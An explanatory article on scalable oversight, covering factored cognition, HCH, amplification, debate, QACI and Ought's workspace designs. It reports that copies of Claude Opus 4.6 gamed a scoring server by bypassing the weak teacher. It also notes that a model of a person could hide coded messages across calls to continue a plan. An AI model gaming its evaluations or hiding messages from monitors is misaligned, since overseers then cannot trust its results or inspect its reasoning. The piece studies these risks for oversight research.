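# Bounded human deliberation as a unit in scalable AI oversight

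## Using short stretches of human thought to supervise AI

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the supervisor as a "bounded overseer", someone who has to evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources and who cannot redo its reasoning. Several of the best-known proposals start with one person answering one question within a fixed time, using only the text in front of them and what they already know. One such episode is a unit of deliberation. The proposals combine many units, or machine imitations of them, into a reasoner or judge that is meant to be stronger than the person who supplied them.

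Developers need a method like this because they use human judgement to train AI systems. People mark outputs as good or bad, and training pushes the system towards the good ones, which works only as long as people can tell which is which. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from advanced AI, gives two examples of where this stops working. One is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than its overseers. The other is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which would take expert lawyers so long to verify that labelling even one would cost too much. The lawyers mainly lack time, but the person judging the Go move also lacks skill, so it is less obvious that more hours would help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that if models come to write millions of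 lines of code too complicated for people to parse, it could become very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended.

On some tasks, people are already less accurate than AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people with web access judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually correct. The raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The human raters were online workers not selected for skill at fact-checking, so these figures are weak evidence about experts. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap across eight sets of safety-related tasks, with committees of three people scoring 62.5% and a Claude Sonnet model scoring 65.3%. They had chosen tasks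 on which both sides make mistakes, which partly explains the similar scores. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so human judgement still provided information that the model's answers lacked.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games, including one about hidden flaws in code. Every method they tried succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

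### Copying people and rewarding what they approve

Imitation learning is the most direct way to train on human judgement. Developers collect examples of people doing a task and train a model to produce what a person would have produced in the same situation. This is comparatively safe because the model stays close to what people do, but for the same reason the model tends to stall near the level of the people it copies. If nobody can write a sound contract of a certain kind, the model has no sound example to learn from. Shah and colleagues add that demonstrations are expensive to gather and do not show which of two answers is better.

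In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's answers instead of performing the task themselves. The system produces several answers, people say which they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Shah and colleagues compare this difference to the distinction in computer science between problems that one can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions one can check quickly (the class NP). A system trained this way can in principle outdo its raters, since they only need to recognise a good answer.

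The reward model learns what raters approve of. Approval and quality go together when raters can check an answer, but training pushes towards approval even when they can't. For example, reward models have been found to favour longer answers. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters like informative answers, which tend to be longer, and that tired or careless raters may use length as a rule of thumb. Raters may also endorse answers that fit their own opinions, which teaches the system to flatter them. Shi and colleagues describe the general result as behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and point out that training builds the rater's errors into the system.

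Anthropic observed a related problem in an experiment that used an objective score and no human raters. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, and a server scored each of their ideas. On mathematics tasks, one copy found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. On a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, another copy ran the program against some tests and used the result. The staff caught both and disqualified the entries. They could still follow what the systems had done, but they warn that they may not always be able to.

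The experiment belongs to a rival line of work, which accepts that supervision will be weak and tries to get good behaviour out of the strong model despite that, whereas proposals built on units of deliberation try to strengthen the supervision. On a scale where 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher and 1 means that it reaches its full potential, two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days, and the nine Claudes got to 0.97 after five more days. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training systems it uses for its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with this approach is theoretical, since nobody yet knows how to design training so that a model reliably generalises from weak supervision in the desired way.

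### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, explains the basic idea with a thought experiment that begins with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many questions by looking up facts, doing calculations and weighing considerations. But if someone asked about a field of physics you had never heard of, you probably couldn't learn enough in that time to answer well.

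Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes to think, but the copies run so much faster than you that their answers appear immediately. You could have one copy look up definitions, another summarise a textbook chapter, and a third check that summary. Ought calls this arrangement a one-step amplification of yourself. In the last stage of the thought experiment, every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, who can do the same, and so on.

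One layer of 100 copies contributes 25 hours of thought. Two layers contain 10,100 copies and contribute about 2,500 hours, more than a full working year. Three layers contain roughly a million copies and contribute about 250,000 hours, or some 125 working years. Yet no copy thinks for longer than 15 minutes or needs to see the whole problem. The copies all start out as ignorant of the physics as you are, and they must write down whatever they learn and pass it on, because none of them will be there for the next question. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for mechanisms like this, which break sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. It left open which abilities such a structure could have and which tasks, if any, it could not do.

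People cannot copy themselves, but a model trained to imitate human deliberation could take the place of the copies. Ought wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, which required data on human thinking. The only concrete way it knew to get such data was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model trained only to imitate these records would be no cleverer than a person with 15 minutes, but it would be fast and available in any number, which is all the thought experiment requires.

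A structure with a million participants would be slow and expensive even if all of them were machines. Developers can address this with distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system. If the slow system is a person with 100 assistants and distillation succeeds, the new model produces in a single step roughly what they would have produced together. The person can then work with 100 copies of the new model, and developers can distil the result again. They hope that capability rises with each round while every step is still based on something a person did or would have done.

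### From Christiano's essays to laboratory safety plans

The idea comes largely from Paul Christiano, who went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, sat on Ought's board, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the goal as "intent alignment," which means that an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do.

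An early essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. A person receives a question and spends a few days on it with all their usual tools, including experiments and talks with friends. They may also ask J any other question and get an immediate answer. R[J] is the function that returns the answers the person reaches this way. If J = R[J], then a few more days of thought with J's help would change none of J's answers, and J reflects the person's considered judgment. At least one such function always exists if it may answer partly at random. The quality of its answers depends on how the person goes about the work.

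The essay also sketches how to build J from a powerful prediction algorithm. In 99% of cases the machine predicts what the person would have answered. In the remaining 1% the person does the work, and the result is added to the record the machine uses to make its predictions. This sketch already contains much of the later programme, except that the unit of human work lasts days instead of minutes. In January 2016 Christiano named a simpler version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same.

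Three proposals for training real systems followed in 2018. Iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues, alternates delegation with distillation. In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers trained on easier tasks help evaluate harder ones. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Ought meanwhile began testing the thought experiment on people. It built software in which users split questions into subquestions, ran a relay in which participants worked together on programming puzzles, and in January 2020 reported on experiments in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time. By September 2022 Ought was publishing a library and a tutorial for composing calls to language models, which could now make the small contributions in place of people.

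Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested a simpler kind of help, in which people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. On difficult tasks, these people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it.

By 2025 this research was an established part of Google DeepMind's safety plan, under the name "amplified oversight". Jain and colleagues explain that the name was changed because "scalable oversight" can also mean supervising a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem. In the plan, amplified oversight is the first step in training an aligned model, and monitoring and security measures are a second line of defence in case the training fails. A person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all the reasons behind it and could reflect on it without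 limit. No real person comes near this, so the plan relies on AI systems to reveal the reasons and reduce what the person has to do. For the contract of several thousand pages, a second AI system points out a flaw in a few lines, and the person judges those lines. Researchers in 2026 use both names. Anthropic wrote in April of that year that the subject, until then discussed mostly in theory, might soon become a practical one.

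### Four assumptions

Shah and colleagues state the working principle that any question too hard to supervise directly should be reduced to questions that people can, by hypothesis, supervise. That hypothesis rests on four assumptions.

1. **A unit can be self-contained.** A person who sees only the question and its accompanying text can answer as well as the task requires. People normally think with more than that. They have last week's failed attempt in mind, half a page of notes, and a colleague who will object. A copy who starts fresh on every question has only a general education and what the question contains.

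2. **Hard problems split into such units.** Some do. To find out whether White can win a chess game, one can ask the same question about the position after each possible move, and so on down to checkmate. Christiano concedes that most questions do not break up so easily. There may also be a minimum of skill and time below which no amount of delegation helps: in *Implementing our considered judgment*, a four-year-old still plays terrible chess with unlimited access to their own considered judgement, because they would not know what to ask. Christiano thinks that an adult with a few days is probably above the threshold and that an adult with a few seconds is not. Fifteen minutes lies somewhere in between.

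3. **Combining the answers preserves their quality.** Good answers to the parts have to add up to a good answer to the whole, even when a few of the parts are wrong. Shah and colleagues caution that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. Copies of one person share that person's biases, so a second copy who checks the first may well miss the same thing.

4. **A model can learn from the units.** A great deal depends on which questions it practises on. Christiano noticed that a predictor trained on random questions could be right 99.999% of the time and still be useless, because nearly all random strings are gibberish and it might fail on every question that means something. The essay's remedy is to draw the training questions from those that people actually ask in the course of answering other questions.

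## What one unit of deliberation is and how it must be self-contained

The most exact definition of the unit comes from Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*. Ought wanted a method for answering questions such as how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good, in which adding hours of human work would keep improving the answers. The usual approach is to give one capable person a two-week deadline to read, take notes, talk to experts and come back with questions. But one person has limited hours, and hiring a group raises problems about who does what, how they communicate and whether adding people keeps improving the answer. Ought simplified the situation until it looked like a problem in algorithm design.

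### H as a function

Ought imagines a helpful person, H, who has 15 minutes to spare. She studied computer science at college and has no other special knowledge, apart from any instructions and training she gets beforehand. She receives a task at a terminal as a string of text and types another string in reply. If she runs out of time, the terminal returns "timeout". This makes H a function from strings to strings. She is also stateless, meaning she carries nothing over from one call to the next. Ought asks whether a program can combine many calls to this function to do things that H cannot do alone.

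The definition depends on three simplifications, one of which is that H is well motivated. This sets aside what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing the work and the person who ordered it want different things. Ought admits that getting real participants to do their best would be a big challenge. If a model later replaces H, the simplification becomes the assumption that the model honestly tries to give H's answer.

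Another simplification is that every worker has about 15 minutes and then leaves the pool for good. This removes most of a manager's usual work, because workers can't grow into a job, follow a project for months or learn from last week's mistake.

Finally, all workers share the same background knowledge, so it doesn't matter who gets which question. Real organisations solve many problems by finding the employee who knows the answer, but in a pool of identical Hs, no one knows more than anyone else. Ought calls this a useful abstraction, though a system built with real people would have to use people whose knowledge differs.

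A mathematical function also returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. People don't, since their answers vary with their mood and what they happened to read that morning. *Implementing our considered judgment* deals with this by holding the person and their surroundings fixed, so the person goes through the same two days each time and only the question and the available help change. Real people can't repeat the same two days in an experiment, but it is possible to predict how one person would behave if they did.

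### Context, memory and other people

A self-contained unit needs only its input and the person's background, so it cannot depend on the larger task, on memories from earlier episodes, or on other people during the episode. It matters whether a dependence is absent or someone has replaced it with text in the input, because replacing it takes work and can fail.

Ought gives examples of tasks that H could easily do. In one, she reads three sentences and decides whether the first two imply the third, which she can do without knowing why anyone wants the answer. In another, she gives a quick impression of how similar two ideas are. This task is less clearly self-contained, because two business plans may look alike to a tax lawyer and quite different to an engineer. H can answer well if the input includes a sentence about the purpose of the comparison. In a third, she names one way the first step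 of a plan could go wrong, and Ought's wording includes the plan's goal along with the step.

Adding text works when the person who writes the question knows which parts of the context matter, but often they do not. For example, a programmer who has spent months on a piece of software may glance at new code for a menu and realise that it will fail on another operating system, because that problem was already in the back of their mind. A colleague writing a question for H about the menu would have had no reason to mention operating systems.

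Tasks also vary in how much they depend on memory. Multiplying two numbers requires no memory of earlier multiplications, while continuing a half-finished proof requires knowing what earlier attempts established and where they failed. Good notes can supply that knowledge. A skill learned from thousands of examples is harder to convey in notes, because people who have it often can't explain how they do it. For example, H may read an excellent description of how to judge a chess position and still judge it badly.

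The definition lets H use what she learned before she starts, including her language, her degree, her general knowledge and any training she receives. Ought sets no limit on this training. H still fits Ought's description after an afternoon of instruction. Five years of medical training would leave her equally self-contained under the definition, but would only move years of learning from the unit into its preparation. A claim that short units can do a task therefore has to state how much training H had.

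Other people matter because they contribute things that nobody thought to request. If someone in a meeting suggests an idea that you tried last week without success, you can say so at once. If your contribution were a unit of deliberation, you would present your report and leave, perhaps before anyone suggested the idea. Text can replace some of this. H can read a list of known objections, or put a subquestion to a copy of herself who plays the critic. But the list contains only the objections that someone foresaw, and the copy has the same background as H.

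The person in *Implementing our considered judgment* can talk to others during a unit of deliberation, so outside information can enter it, but the unit keeps no memory between calls. Results from one design therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

Reading time also limits how much H can learn from the input. At 250 words a minute, H could read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, with no time left to think. *Implementing our considered judgment* allows questions and answers of up to one gigabyte each, or roughly 170 million words. Reading that much would take more than five working years, but the person has a few days. They can write programs to search the file, but they have to know what to search for. So H may be unable to use information even when it is in the input.

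### Why the time is short

The main reason for the limit is the cost of training data. Ought chose short contributions mainly with machine learning in mind, though it also considered that they might be the most practical way to buy human thought. If a developer needs a billion examples of people answering questions, collecting them would take about 83,000 working years at ten minutes each, and 2.7 billion years at 1,000 days each. The shortest episode that still works is therefore the cheapest. But it must be long enough for H to read and understand the question, think, and write down her result.

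Safety is a weaker reason for keeping episodes short. A ten-minute limit does not prevent a longer plot, because a model of a person could hide coded messages in its answers and continue its plan in the next call. Training the model to answer only the question in front of it protects against this. Short episodes do make supervision easier in one respect, because everything that passes from one to the next has to be written down, where other people or machines can inspect it. Someone who thinks alone for three years may hand over only a single document at the end.

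A thought experiment shows how much the definition depends on the time limit. In it, a model takes any question and returns the answer an average person would give after thinking for a time t. The operator can choose any t, and the cost of running the model is proportional to t. For the same price, the operator could run the model once with t set to 1,000 days or chain together 144,000 ten-minute runs.

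A human (H) who thinks for 1,000 days still fits most of Ought's definition, because she takes in a string, returns a string and remembers nothing from earlier calls. During the call, however, she can learn a new science, abandon her first few approaches and change her mind about what the question means. She doesn't need memories from earlier calls because she can learn everything she needs within one. Calling the unit self-contained therefore means very little if it can be any length. The claim becomes stronger, and more doubtful, as the time limit gets shorter.

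It is also uncertain whether a developer could train such a model on ten-minute examples. Long thought may be like long multiplication, which uses the same steps as short multiplication, so a system that has learned the steps from small numbers can apply them to large ones. Or someone in the third month of work on a problem may be in states of mind that nobody reaches in ten minutes, which the examples would not cover. A model that simulated a brain step by step might avoid this problem, because more time would only mean more steps, but its success would not show whether 144,000 separate people could have done the same work. In practice, a developer would probably also train the model on books and papers that took people years to write, so the ten-minute limit would apply to only a small part of its training data.

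### Real, predicted and idealised people

H can be a living person at a terminal, a prediction of that person, or an idealised person in circumstances no one has experienced. The choice affects what H can know and how anyone could check H's answers.

A predicted person's answers are limited by the information used to make the prediction. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, if developers stopped adding information about the outside world to the predictor's record, the predictor would still give reasonable answers but would lose track of current circumstances. A predicted person also can't discover new facts. If asked exactly how much Mars weighs when the evidence isn't available, the best answer they could give is to recommend a measurement.

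A model of H may also be accurate for the questions people normally ask but unreliable for the odd ones that an automated process produces. Suppose a person flips 100,000 coins to generate a random question, and the result spells out a sensible question about scientific method. They may well conclude that something suspicious is going on, and it is hard to predict what they would do next. A prediction would also be practically impossible to test, since the event will never happen.

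Before Ought's H, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) used an idealised person to define a goal for an AI system. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable, instead of a list of valuable things. The proposal combines a mathematical model of one human brain with an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The simulated person thinks for as long as they want, uses the computer however they like, and then produces a definition of what is good. The AI's goal is to do well by that definition.

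The AI only has to reason about the outcome of this simulation and never has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is simple to state but far too large to count. People can already predict a few things about the outcome with some confidence, for example that the simulated person would condemn torture, and the hope is that an AI could do the same.

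That hope requires the AI to understand people from the data in the definition. A commenter on Christiano's forum post about the proposal, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, raised a good objection. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data (a short code from which no one can feasibly recover the original) and an instruction to find the data that matches it. The definition would pick out the same person, and we would be as sure as before that this person condemns torture. But the AI could not derive this from the definition, because it could not reverse the hash. So we cannot safely assume that the AI can draw every conclusion we can. The original proposal includes the brain data itself, which makes the problem smaller, but a weak AI may still be unable to build a usable model of a person from it.

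Another commenter suggested that someone who had to spend 100 years in a box answering a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could first create a pleasant environment and a community to work with, perhaps made of copies of themselves or simulations of other people. This implies that a solitary thinker would probably need company. A further critic pointed out that the first person would have to design this society alone while keeping their own values from drifting, which the critic thought was far too hard. Christiano also thought that the person's values could change because someone who finds a computer of infinite power will realise that they are in a hypothetical situation, and may then think differently about how much people in such situations matter.

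*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that someone has to decide whose brain to copy, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. They also have to decide whether the simulated person can feel hunger. The essay's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but people's capacity to suffer is also part of why they care about others. The essay concludes that these seemingly technical choices implicitly decide moral questions.

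Christiano believed the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In a later reply in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, he separated two ideas in the proposal. The first was to model a person in a box by finding the simplest model that fits their observed inputs and outputs. He thought that other approaches had mostly replaced this idea and that the box had never been necessary. The second, more important idea was to work out a person's values by asking what they would decide in favourable conditions.

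The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a much shorter episode for the same purpose. A program on a user's computer creates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, which serves as the "question". The user spends a day with it and sends back an answer. The AI begins to pursue its goal only after that. The goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request to define what the AI should aim for. Leake and Persson build up the mathematics of the scheme step by step in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

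The content of the real answer hardly matters, because the random file and the answer serve to identify which day and which person the definition is about. That day is already over, so the AI cannot influence the person to get an easier goal. The user does not have to solve the whole problem in one day. In the imagined case, they can write down their progress and reply with a formula that refers to another imagined day, on which the same person receives these notes and continues. Every new day starts from the same state of mind, so anything the user wants to keep has to fit into the file.

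The QACI user is similar to Ought's H, but has a day instead of 15 minutes. The person in the 2012 proposal has a continuous memory and unlimited time, while the QACI user depends completely on written notes. Sceptics doubt that someone who loses their memory every day would ever solve a problem that the world's researchers have not solved. Defenders reply that a gigabyte can hold a great deal of text, including software that the user can run on later days to organise it, but the user still has only one day to read. Suggested extensions would let several people work together or talk by video between their imagined days, reducing the reliance on a single isolated thinker. The scheme also needs a correct mathematical account of what would have happened if the file had been different, and an AI that reliably pursues the goal it is given, neither of which exists yet.

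### How much H may read

In high-bandwidth oversight, the human overseer, H, can read as much of her input as she has time for. She has between 15 minutes and a day, accepts requests in ordinary language, and can look at the results of work she delegates. In low-bandwidth oversight, H may see only inputs from a fixed, fairly small set. She can pass longer material to other copies of herself but may not read it.

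Christiano has guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10^30 would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases. Normal English is more predictable, so the range from 10^8 to 10^30 corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary text. An H who reads for her full 15 minutes could face any of about 10^15,000 word sequences.

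The restriction is for security. Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn H against the people she is supposed to help. No one can check her reaction to every possible page of text, but if the set of inputs is small enough, developers have a realistic chance of finding the dangerous ones in advance.

Since the restricted set of inputs is finite, developers could in principle record H's response to each input and replace her with a lookup table. If no arrangement of such tables could do a task, no arrangement of low-bandwidth Hs could do it either. The restriction also keeps H from using knowledge that she can apply only when she sees the whole of something. For example, a translator who sees a few words at a time will translate worse than one who reads the full sentence.

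Christiano accepts this loss for individual units but thinks that many of them together can make up for some of it. He describes a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and supports this with a simpler claim about two lines that meet at an angle. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. After three informal rounds, he believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that many small units could therefore recognise a picture, but three rounds are little evidence. Even if he is right, people do not normally recognise cats this way. They would first have to work out an explicit method of reasoning, and the AI would learn that method instead of learning from how people normally think.

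A high-bandwidth H can make up for missing context by reading a few pages, while a low-bandwidth H can read only a sentence or two. If a task can't be split into pieces that suit a high-bandwidth H, it can't be split into pieces that suit a low-bandwidth H either. Experiments in which people read whole pages can therefore provide evidence against both versions, but their success would directly support only the high-bandwidth version.

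### Ordinary thought and years of learning

On one view, this resembles how people ordinarily think more than it may seem to, because ordinary thinking is already factored. Most people cannot see the answer to 12 × 17 immediately, so they work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and then 170 + 34. Similarly, someone choosing a present for a friend might consider what her hobbies are or what she has complained about recently. On this view, someone who thinks about a problem for a hundred years also does it by posing and solving small problems, so factoring does not distinguish them from an H with 15 minutes.

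The evidence for this comes from introspection, but it is easy to reproduce, and it counters the complaint that factored cognition is an alien way of thinking. It does not show that short units are enough. A person thinking alone constantly switches between asking and answering questions, and an answer often reveals that the question was a bad one. H has only 15 minutes to do this. She also receives the results of other people's work as text, without the understanding they gained while producing it.

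Ought was doubtful too. It imagined a simple algorithm f that takes a task x and a number n, and may call H up to n times. In its strongest form, the hope was that one such f could match any other method of solving any task if n is large enough. Ought pointed out that this claim is not yet precise, because judging which of two solutions is better can be too hard for a person. Defining the better solution as the one people would prefer after ideal reflection would require an account of ideal reflection, which is more or less what the project was trying to find.

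Ought thought it reasonable to expect the strong version to be false. If it were true, H and f together would match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and any task that now takes people years of learning could be done without that learning. Ought kept the goal because it might lead to systems that work well in practice even if they eventually reach a limit. It was also willing to consider enormous numbers of calls to H, since machines would make most of them.

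The argument about ordinary thought does not remove this doubt, because even if all thinking proceeds through small problems, a stranger may not be able to solve each of them. A stranger can work out 10 × 17 in a few seconds. But to say what would make your friend happy, they would need a description of her, and you might not be able to write down everything you have learned about her over ten years.

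## How units are combined into a larger reasoner

A stranger with 15 minutes can do some arithmetic or check a short argument but cannot write a research paper, so larger tasks depend on how strangers pass their work to one another. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the possible arrangements from simplest to most elaborate, drawing mostly on Christiano's work. Each arrangement is a different version of f(x, n), the algorithm that solves a task x with at most n calls to H.

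The simplest algorithm makes a single call, so f(x, n) = H(x). H reads the task, thinks and replies. This solves only the problems that a person can solve in 15 minutes.

### A chain of people who pass notes

To spend more time on the task, the algorithm can call H again and show her what the previous H wrote. For three calls, Ought writes this as:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call happens first. That H sees the task, the number 2 (two calls remain after hers), and the placeholder "init" (nobody has written notes yet). The next H sees the task, the number 1, and the first H's notes. The last H sees a 0 and knows that whatever she writes will be the final answer. In general, if a_0 is "init" and a_k = H(x, n − k, a_(k−1)), then f(x, n) = a_n.

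A long chain of people can sketch, criticise and revise much as one person would. But each person needs time to both read the notes and improve them, so the notes cannot grow beyond a few pages, however long the chain is. Anything earlier people learned that does not fit on those pages is lost.

### A tree of people who ask questions

H can also delegate. In the recursive arrangement she receives the task together with access to helpers, who can call helpers of their own, as long as everyone together makes no more than n calls:

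f(x, n) = H(x, H_(limit n))

Ought illustrates this with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The first H sees a workspace with the question at the top, an empty body for her subquestions, and an empty space for her reply. She asks for 300 × 5019, and the answer 1,505,700 appears in the body. She then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She needs no help with 1 × 5019, so she next asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019, gets 1,761,669, and sends that as her reply.

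Three other people did the arithmetic in workspaces structured the same way, and any of them could have split their question further. The person with 300 × 5019 could have asked for 3 × 5019 and appended two zeros, without knowing that the original question involved 351. The example works so well because H learned rules at school that guarantee the parts add up to the whole, but few questions have such rules.

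A real tree can make only a limited number of calls, so it needs a way to divide them. Ought gives each workspace a budget, and H decides how much of it a helper may use. Suppose H has 20 calls left and allows the helper working on 300 × 5019 to use up to five. If the helper uses only two, only those two are deducted from H's budget, and she can use the other three elsewhere.

### The clock

Helpers answer immediately in the thought experiment, but real helpers take time. If H's clock keeps running while she waits, the whole tree has to finish within the 15 minutes of the person at the top, which would defeat the purpose of having helpers.

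One of the three remedies Ought considered was to stop H's clock until the answer arrives, but H would keep thinking while she waited, so her thinking time would no longer be limited.

Another approach is to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new person each time an answer arrives. In the multiplication example, one worker would ask for 300 × 5019 and leave. Another would find the question and its answer, decide to ask for 50 × 5019, and leave too. Anything the workers thought but did not write down would be lost.

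H could also write a short program to combine the answers, such as "add these three numbers", and leave before the answers arrive. This suits multiplication, but H can't change her plan when an answer surprises her.

Ought preferred to change workers and let them add notes. This makes the unit smaller than it first appeared, because H makes one move in a question that other people began instead of spending 15 minutes on a question of her own. She also has to work out from the page why they asked what they asked. Ought's workers have to manage without their memories every time they ask for help, whereas people who solve a problem alone have to do so only when they return to it after a break.

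### Pointers

In all of these arrangements, any message from one person to another has to be short enough to read in 15 minutes. Such a group could not sort a list of a million numbers, because the list would be too long to give to the first H. Ought solves this with pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A person can pass a pointer on without looking at the data, or open it to see what it contains.

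In the multiplication example, H could put square brackets around the numbers and ask "What is [300] × [5019]?" The next person sees "What is #1 × #2?", where #1 and #2 are pointers to the numbers. She can ask a helper whether #1 equals 1, or open #2 and see 5019. A book can be a series of pointers, each opening to a few sentences and another pointer, so a person can start a long novel and read only as much as she needs.

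Working with pointers is a lot like programming. To count the items in list #1, H asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If it isn't, she asks for the list without its first item and receives it as #2. She asks another H for the length of #2, adds 1, and replies with the result. Counting a list of a million items this way would take about a million people, none of whom would see an item. Since H chose her steps without looking at the data, a computer can record them once and reuse them for every list.

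People in the tree never change the data behind a pointer. Someone who sorts list #1 returns a new list and leaves #1 as it was. If people could alter shared data, a change might affect someone in a distant part of the tree, and H would have to guess at consequences she cannot see. Because they can't, Ought can describe H's job in one line: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

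### Follow-up questions and revisions

In a basic tree, each helper answers only one question. If H asks for the size of an American football field and then wants to know about a soccer field, she has to ask someone who has not seen the first question. Christiano's extension, strong HCH, gives H pointers to people as well as to data. Ought writes @1 for a helper who has not received any messages yet. When H asks @1 about football, she gets an answer and @2, a pointer to the same helper with that exchange in memory. If she then asks @2 about soccer, she gets @3. She can still go back to @2, which has no memory of the soccer question, and ask something different, or have @2 and @3 debate a question. Weak HCH is the version without these additions.

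Software can save the state of a model and resume it many times, but no one can do this with a person. Ought instead saves the workspace and shows it to a different worker each time. This works only if the workspace contains enough to put the new worker in roughly the same state of mind as the previous one.

Ought also considered letting H overwrite parts of a workspace. To work out how many dimes would fill a bathtub, an H might keep the volume of a dime in one slot and a list of possible approaches in another. A later H could replace the volume with the results of trying each approach, which would keep the workspace short. But the next H wouldn't know the volume had ever been there, whereas one person working on the problem throughout would remember it. Ought suggested that it might be best to stop imitating one continuous thinker and instead give each H 15 minutes to make one good change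 to the workspace.

Workspaces can also stay open after someone has replied. A question about the number of cars in the United States would start with the reply "I don't know", and each H who sees it would make a small improvement or pass. When a reply changes, the system marks the workspaces that depend on it as stale, and other people update them. The result depends less on any one H, because later workers can repair her mistakes. In an ordinary tree, a bad decision by the person at the top spoils the final answer however good the rest of the work is. But H sees only one workspace at a time, so an algorithm has to choose which one most needs attention, and a poor choice could waste a lot of work.

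### Looking at the whole tree

When each person sees only a small part of the work, a tree of workspaces can fail even though each step looked sensible to the person who took it. Ought proposes a "Reflect" command that gives H a pointer to the entire tree. She can then ask helpers how the tree used its budget, or whether any part of it searched through more than a million possibilities.

If the pointer also covers the questions above hers, H can find out why someone asked her question. For example, a helper who does not know which unit to use can have the tree examined and learn that square metres would be most useful. H can recover context that the questioner left out this way, but only if she suspects that something is missing. Understanding a large tree is also a hard problem, which people would again have to split into small parts. Ought saw that this might be circular, because people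 may need to examine the tree to find out why it fails at hard problems, but may not be able to examine it until it can solve them.

In meta-execution, a tree of people makes each decision that a single H would otherwise make. The tree receives the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 stands for the workspace that H would have seen. Someone who opens #1 learns only that it is a question starting with word #2 and continuing with words #3. Opening #2 shows that the word starts with letter #4, and opening #4 reveals the letter R. Meta-execution replaces H with M_H, where M_H is the original arrangement of calls to H.

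Using a tree of calls to make each decision multiplies the number of calls. If a task takes 1,000 decisions and each takes 1,000 calls, the task takes a million calls. But nobody has to read a whole page, so H need never see all of a text that would make her malfunction. An overseer who is allowed to read only a sentence or two can therefore take part in work on long documents, though she has less influence on the answer because she only helps to decide how someone should decide.

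Conversations with people outside the tree need separate treatment, because each message changes the situation and cannot be retracted. Ought suggests starting a new task after each message from the user. The task is to decide what to say next, given a pointer to the transcript so far, and the system can reuse any earlier work that the new message does not affect.

### HCH and its circular definition

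With an unlimited budget, the recursive arrangement becomes HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano defines it using an imaginary man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself without end.

In the comments, Richard Kennaway asked how this process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does the copy, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this happens if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, but said it need not happen if he answers whatever he can and asks the machine only about simpler parts. Suppose Hugh could prove a mathematical conjecture only if he had three smaller results. A copy who receives one of these may break it down again, until some copy can prove the part he is given. The proofs then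 go back up the tree of copies to Hugh.

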